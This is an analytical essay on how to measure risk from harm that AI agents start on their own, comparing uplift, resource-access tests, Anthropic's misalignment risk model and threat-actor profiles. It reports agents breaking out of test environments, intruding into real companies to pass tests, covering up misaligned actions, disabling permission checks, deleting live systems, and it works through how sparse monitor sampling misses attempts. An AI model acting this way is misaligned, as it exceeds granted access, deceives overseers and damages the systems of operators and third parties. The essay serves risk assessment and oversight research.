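Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses a similar comparison. It is crossed if AI has doubled the pace of progress that people achieved before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. Both judgements can be right, because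 a model can speed up research a great deal without attempting any harm.

### What a resource adds to the AI

A third approach compares the same AI with and without a resource, such as internet access, money or human helpers. Suppose the hypothetical AI would have only a 1% chance of success on each of its 10 attempts without internet access, giving an expected 0.1 successes. With access, the expected number is 0.5, so access adds 0.4.

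Comparing an AI agent's performance with and without internet access is the closest equivalent to uplift in its original sense. Both compare a single actor's attempts at the same task with and without help, but here the AI is the actor and the internet is the help. The baseline is no longer zero, and the result is directly relevant to whether a developer or customer should give the agent access, which they have to decide anyway.

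It is also fairly easy to test. Researchers can instruct a model to carry out the attack in an isolated test environment, give half the runs a simulated version of the resource, and compare the success rates. About 280 runs in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 5%. That is a small trial for an AI agent, though it would be a large one with human volunteers. Human helpers would be harder to simulate, since people who know they are playing a role in a test may be more or less suspicious than real contractors.

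The calculation above assumes that the AI makes 10 attempts whether or not it has access. In practice, a resource may also lead to more attempts. If the AI would try only twice without the internet, the expected number of successes without access is 0.02 and the resource adds 0.48. More generally, the added number of successes is

A₁p₁ − A₀p₀

where A is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each succeeds, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the resource. Capability tests can estimate only the two values of p, so researchers also need propensity tests to estimate the two values of A.

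The UK AI Security Institute's test in July comes close to a real example of uplift to an AI, because the institute deliberately gave the models internet access. A security blogger reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models and recorded 19 separate actions against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Internet access evidently affects different models very differently, so one model's result is not enough to decide what another should be allowed to do. But without matching runs that had no internet access, these figures do not measure how much the access added.

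A small difference can also be misleading. If an AI had 20 expected successes without the internet and 20.4 with it, access would again add only 0.4, although the AI would be far too dangerous to run even without it. Testing resources separately could also miss most of the danger of granting them together. An agent with money may be unable to spend it without the internet, and one with internet access may need money to rent a server. An agent may also obtain a resource it was refused. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to prevent this.

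### The world with and without the deployment

Releasing a model has wider effects than granting a single permission, so the most complete comparison is between the world with the model in use and the world without it. However, it is hard to work out what would happen without the model.

If the developer of the invented AI withdrew it, customers might move all 10 million runs to a competitor's model. Suppose the competitor's model is equally good at the attack but attempts it half as often. There would then be 0.25 expected successes without the original model, so deploying it adds 0.25. If the competitor's model instead attempts the attack twice as often, there would be one expected success without the original model, and deploying it appears to prevent half an attack, even though the model under assessment is the same in both cases.

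Other effects are harder still to predict. Some of the work would go to people, who have their own rates of crime and error, and some would not get done. The original model might have found software flaws before criminals did, or its release might have led competitors to hurry. Nobody can observe the world both with and without the release, or randomly release the same model to some worlds and not others.

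Anthropic reports two versions of this comparison. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Absolute risk serves as a check on marginal risk, because each of five companies could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk from all five was large.

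A with-and-without comparison can also avoid the zero baseline when AI is only one possible cause of a disaster, since the disaster could happen for other reasons. In February, Anthropic gave priority to forms of sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, for example by half. If that chance were 2% without the sabotage, it would be 3% with it. This increase is well defined, but nobody knows the baseline accurately enough to detect a difference of one percentage point.

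### Anthropic's estimate without a human baseline

Another option is to estimate the risk from misaligned AI directly instead of extending uplift. Anthropic attempted this in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July.

The calculation starts from a definition of misalignment that applies to single computations rather than whole models. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from all such computations after accounting for safeguards.

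Anthropic then divides this total. It sets aside misalignment that someone has engineered on purpose and harm that falls outside its eight listed pathways, after arguing that both risks are low. What remains is misalignment that emerges naturally from training and leads to one of the eight kinds of harm. Anthropic sorts it into three groups:

- known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists
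- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations and could be missed in testing.

For each group, the risk is a product of three factors,

R = P × H × F

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and F is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum of the three products. No human attacker or human baseline appears anywhere in the calculation.

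| Group | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Most of these judgements rest on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If models cannot hide misconduct well, the company can treat a lack of evidence as a sign that serious misconduct is rare. Anthropic found that its models were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions.

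The factors are therefore less independent than the multiplication suggests. Suppose Anthropic put P at 1% and F at 10% for some kind of misalignment. If its models were better at hiding than it thought, the true values might be 10% and 50%, and the risk would be 50 times as large as its estimate. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

The argument that safeguards would prevent most harm assumes that a model trying to do harm would probably have to try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest. How well this works depends on how much the monitors read. As Mowshowitz describes the system, one monitor samples 5% of certain runs in which models use tools, and another samples 0.2% of some other traffic. If a monitor recognised every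 attempt it read, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts at 5% coverage, but about a 10% chance at 0.2%. A single irreversible attempt would have a 95% chance of being missed even at 5% coverage.

Mowshowitz also doubts that monitoring leads to noticing. Anthropic did not notice its models' intrusions into real companies until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the missed transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

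### Why the rating rose to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, it still rated the risk "very low" but higher than before. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively covered up such actions. It did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

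In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and the security blogger identifies the UK institute's test of Mythos 5 as the main one. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts of that test. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. For example, the attack on Hugging Face had made it less confident that severe misalignment would arise only if a developer deliberately trained for it.

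The rating rose although Anthropic had not calculated a higher value for any factor. This was a sensible response to evidence that cast doubt on the assumptions behind several factors at once. But the rating therefore came from a judgement about the whole argument, and an outsider could not reproduce it by multiplying the factors.

Mowshowitz accepts that the three-factor formula is true but questions whether it is useful, since nobody can measure most of the factors. He notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and leans towards "medium". He thinks Anthropic could not consistently have kept "very low" in any case, because it rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low".

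He also objects that the estimate concentrates on AI systems that do harm on purpose. At OpenAI, much of the damage was a side effect of agents' attempts to pass a test. An assessment built around deliberate sabotage could underestimate harm from agents that are indifferent to what they break.

### The AI agent as a new kind of threat actor

Security analysts often write a profile of a threat actor instead of calculating a risk. The profile describes who the actor is, what it can do and how to recognise it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) applies this method to an AI agent outside human control. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety, and believe the paper is the first formal profile of a threat actor that isn't human.

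They use the Diamond Model, a standard way of describing a computer intrusion by its adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. An analyst can use the model even when some of these are unknown, which suits an actor whose reasoning may be unreadable. Investigators cannot interview an escaped AI or question its associates, but they may be able to see which servers it uses.

The paper contains two profiles. In one, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money. It has learned to protect itself because this helps it pursue its goal, and its victims are whoever has the resources it needs. In the other, an institution such as a defence ministry gives an agent broad access to its systems, and the agent pursues its targets in ways that nobody intended. This agent has no need to break in, so investigators know exactly which system is acting, but it is hard to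 recognise that the agent is causing damage rather than doing its job.

Bollinger and colleagues consider the second profile more urgent because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. They cite a December 2025 case in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

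Bollinger and colleagues warn that calling an AI a threat actor "risks anthropomorphising" it. AI systems do not have intentions the way people do, and phrases such as "evading detection" may not accurately describe the underlying computation. They mention researchers in the 1970s who credited apes with more language than the evidence supported. Bollinger and colleagues keep the vocabulary because security analysts already know it, and make no claim about whether machines have intentions.

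An analyst who imagines a human adversary will look for an ideology, associates and a campaign lasting weeks, but an AI agent may have no ideology or associates and could finish in hours. Investigators can at first trace the agent to the company that trained it and whoever set it running, but this becomes harder once it has its own infrastructure.

In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not check their profiles against a confirmed real case. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a partial test. The agents wanted a passing score, not power like the agent in the first profile. Unlike the agent in the second, they broke into a company that had given them no access. But the attack closely matched a warning sign that the interviewed experts had recommended, the use of highly sophisticated methods for a trivial objective. Lineage was useful too, although OpenAI took a week to recognise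 the agents as its own.

A profile helps people detect an AI actor, but it cannot be used to estimate how often one will appear. Incident counts provide only partial evidence of this. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over that period. These counts cannot be converted into a rate per run, because people are more likely to share conversations in which an AI behaves strangely and more people were using agents by the end of the period.

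### Means, motive and opportunity

The division that METR used in its survey of four companies could replace uplift altogether. Unlike an uplift study, it does not take the motive as given. It also works for human attackers, so analysts could use it for both AI-initiated harm and human misuse of AI.

In the invented case, the rate of one attempt in a million runs reflects motive, while means and opportunity together produce the 5% chance of success. Separating the two figures helps a developer choose a response, because better training might reduce the attempts, and tighter permissions or monitoring might reduce the chance of success.

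"Motive" is a poor word for some cases, though. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had the same motive as a well-behaved model, which was to finish the exercise, but they differed in what they would do to finish it. "Propensity" is a better term because it covers recklessness and doesn't require a wish to cause harm.

Propensity can be impossible to establish after the event, even when the means and opportunity are obvious. The security blogger describes a case from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It can't confirm this because its monitoring did not cover any of these agents, and staff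 learned of them only from the damage.

Propensity is also hard to measure in advance. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic cautions that its estimates of how often models misbehave come from searches designed to find interesting failures, often in scenarios tailored to particular models. If one model fails less often than another, the researchers may not have found the scenarios that would make it fail.

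Means, motive and opportunity also affect one another. An agent that never attempts an intrusion in a sealed environment may attempt one when it has internet access, so an analyst cannot treat its propensity as fixed and multiply it by its opportunities. The three are therefore more useful as a checklist of what an assessment has to cover than as a formula.

### Which measures keep what made uplift useful

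| Measure | What it compares | Result in the invented case | What it could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | The AI with nothing | 0.5 | Any response to absolute risk |
| Human expert | The AI's success rate with a person's | Twice as good | Closer study of capability |
| Added resource | The AI with and without the resource | 0.4 | Granting or refusing a permission |
| With and without deployment | Two possible worlds | From 0.25 more to 0.5 fewer | A decision on release, if anyone could estimate it |
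| Anthropic's risk model | Nothing | A word such as "low" | Publication and further study |
| Threat-actor profile | The AI with known kinds of attacker | None | An investigation |
| Means, motive and opportunity | Nothing | One attempt in a million runs, and 5% success | Different responses to each part |

Only the resource comparison keeps everything that made uplift useful, and it applies to a narrower question. It can help a bank decide whether to give its agent internet access, but it cannot establish whether the agent is safe without that access. Comparing worlds keeps the idea of uplift and covers the broadest question, but its estimates currently depend mostly on guesses about what competitors and customers would do.

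Uplift measured from a zero baseline is uplift in name only. A comparison with a human expert keeps the form of uplift but measures skill instead of risk, so "relative capability" would be a clearer name for it. The remaining three approaches are not presented as uplift and address the AI's own conduct more directly, but they do not give a single number that people can compare across models.

### Keeping uplift for misuse and adding a second measure

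There is a good case for reserving "uplift" for help given to people, which is how company thresholds and laboratory trials already use the word. If it also covered what an AI could do on its own, a company could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from a trial with novices, and readers might conclude that the model was unlikely to attack anyone by itself.

Developers could also report a second measure, the expected harm from actions that no human sought, for a stated number of runs and set of permissions. For the invented AI, a developer would report 0.5 expected successes in 10 million runs with internet access, and 0.1 without it. This measure gives both an absolute figure for assessing safety and a comparison of resources for deciding permissions.

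The two measures can be added. In the earlier example, AI raised the expected number of successful human attacks from 1 to 2. If the same model is also expected to carry out 0.5 successful attacks by itself, the total rises from 1 to 2.5. Uplift accounts for 1 of the extra 1.5, so a developer who measured only uplift would miss a third of the increase.

Companies could build on existing work. For example, the second measure would fit well in Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, which followed the pilot by Bowman and colleagues.

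One objection to separate measures is that they can leave gaps, as the thresholds for weapons and misalignment already do. To avoid this, the second measure would have to cover every kind of severe harm, including an AI's acquisition of weapons, and not only sabotage inside AI companies. Analysts would also need a rule for mixed cases. If a criminal's AI agent attacks the intended victim and then another the criminal never wanted to harm, the first attack is misuse and the second is AI-initiated. If an AI recruits a person who shares its aim, analysts should count the attack once and record both causes.

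A more serious objection is that an estimate of how often a model attacks without being asked would be much less reliable than an estimate of uplift. Uplift trials have wide margins of error, but they measure events that happen often enough to count. If a model launches an unrequested attack once in a million runs, testing may never reveal it. Developers could report a range instead of a single figure, along with the number of test runs and the model's permissions.
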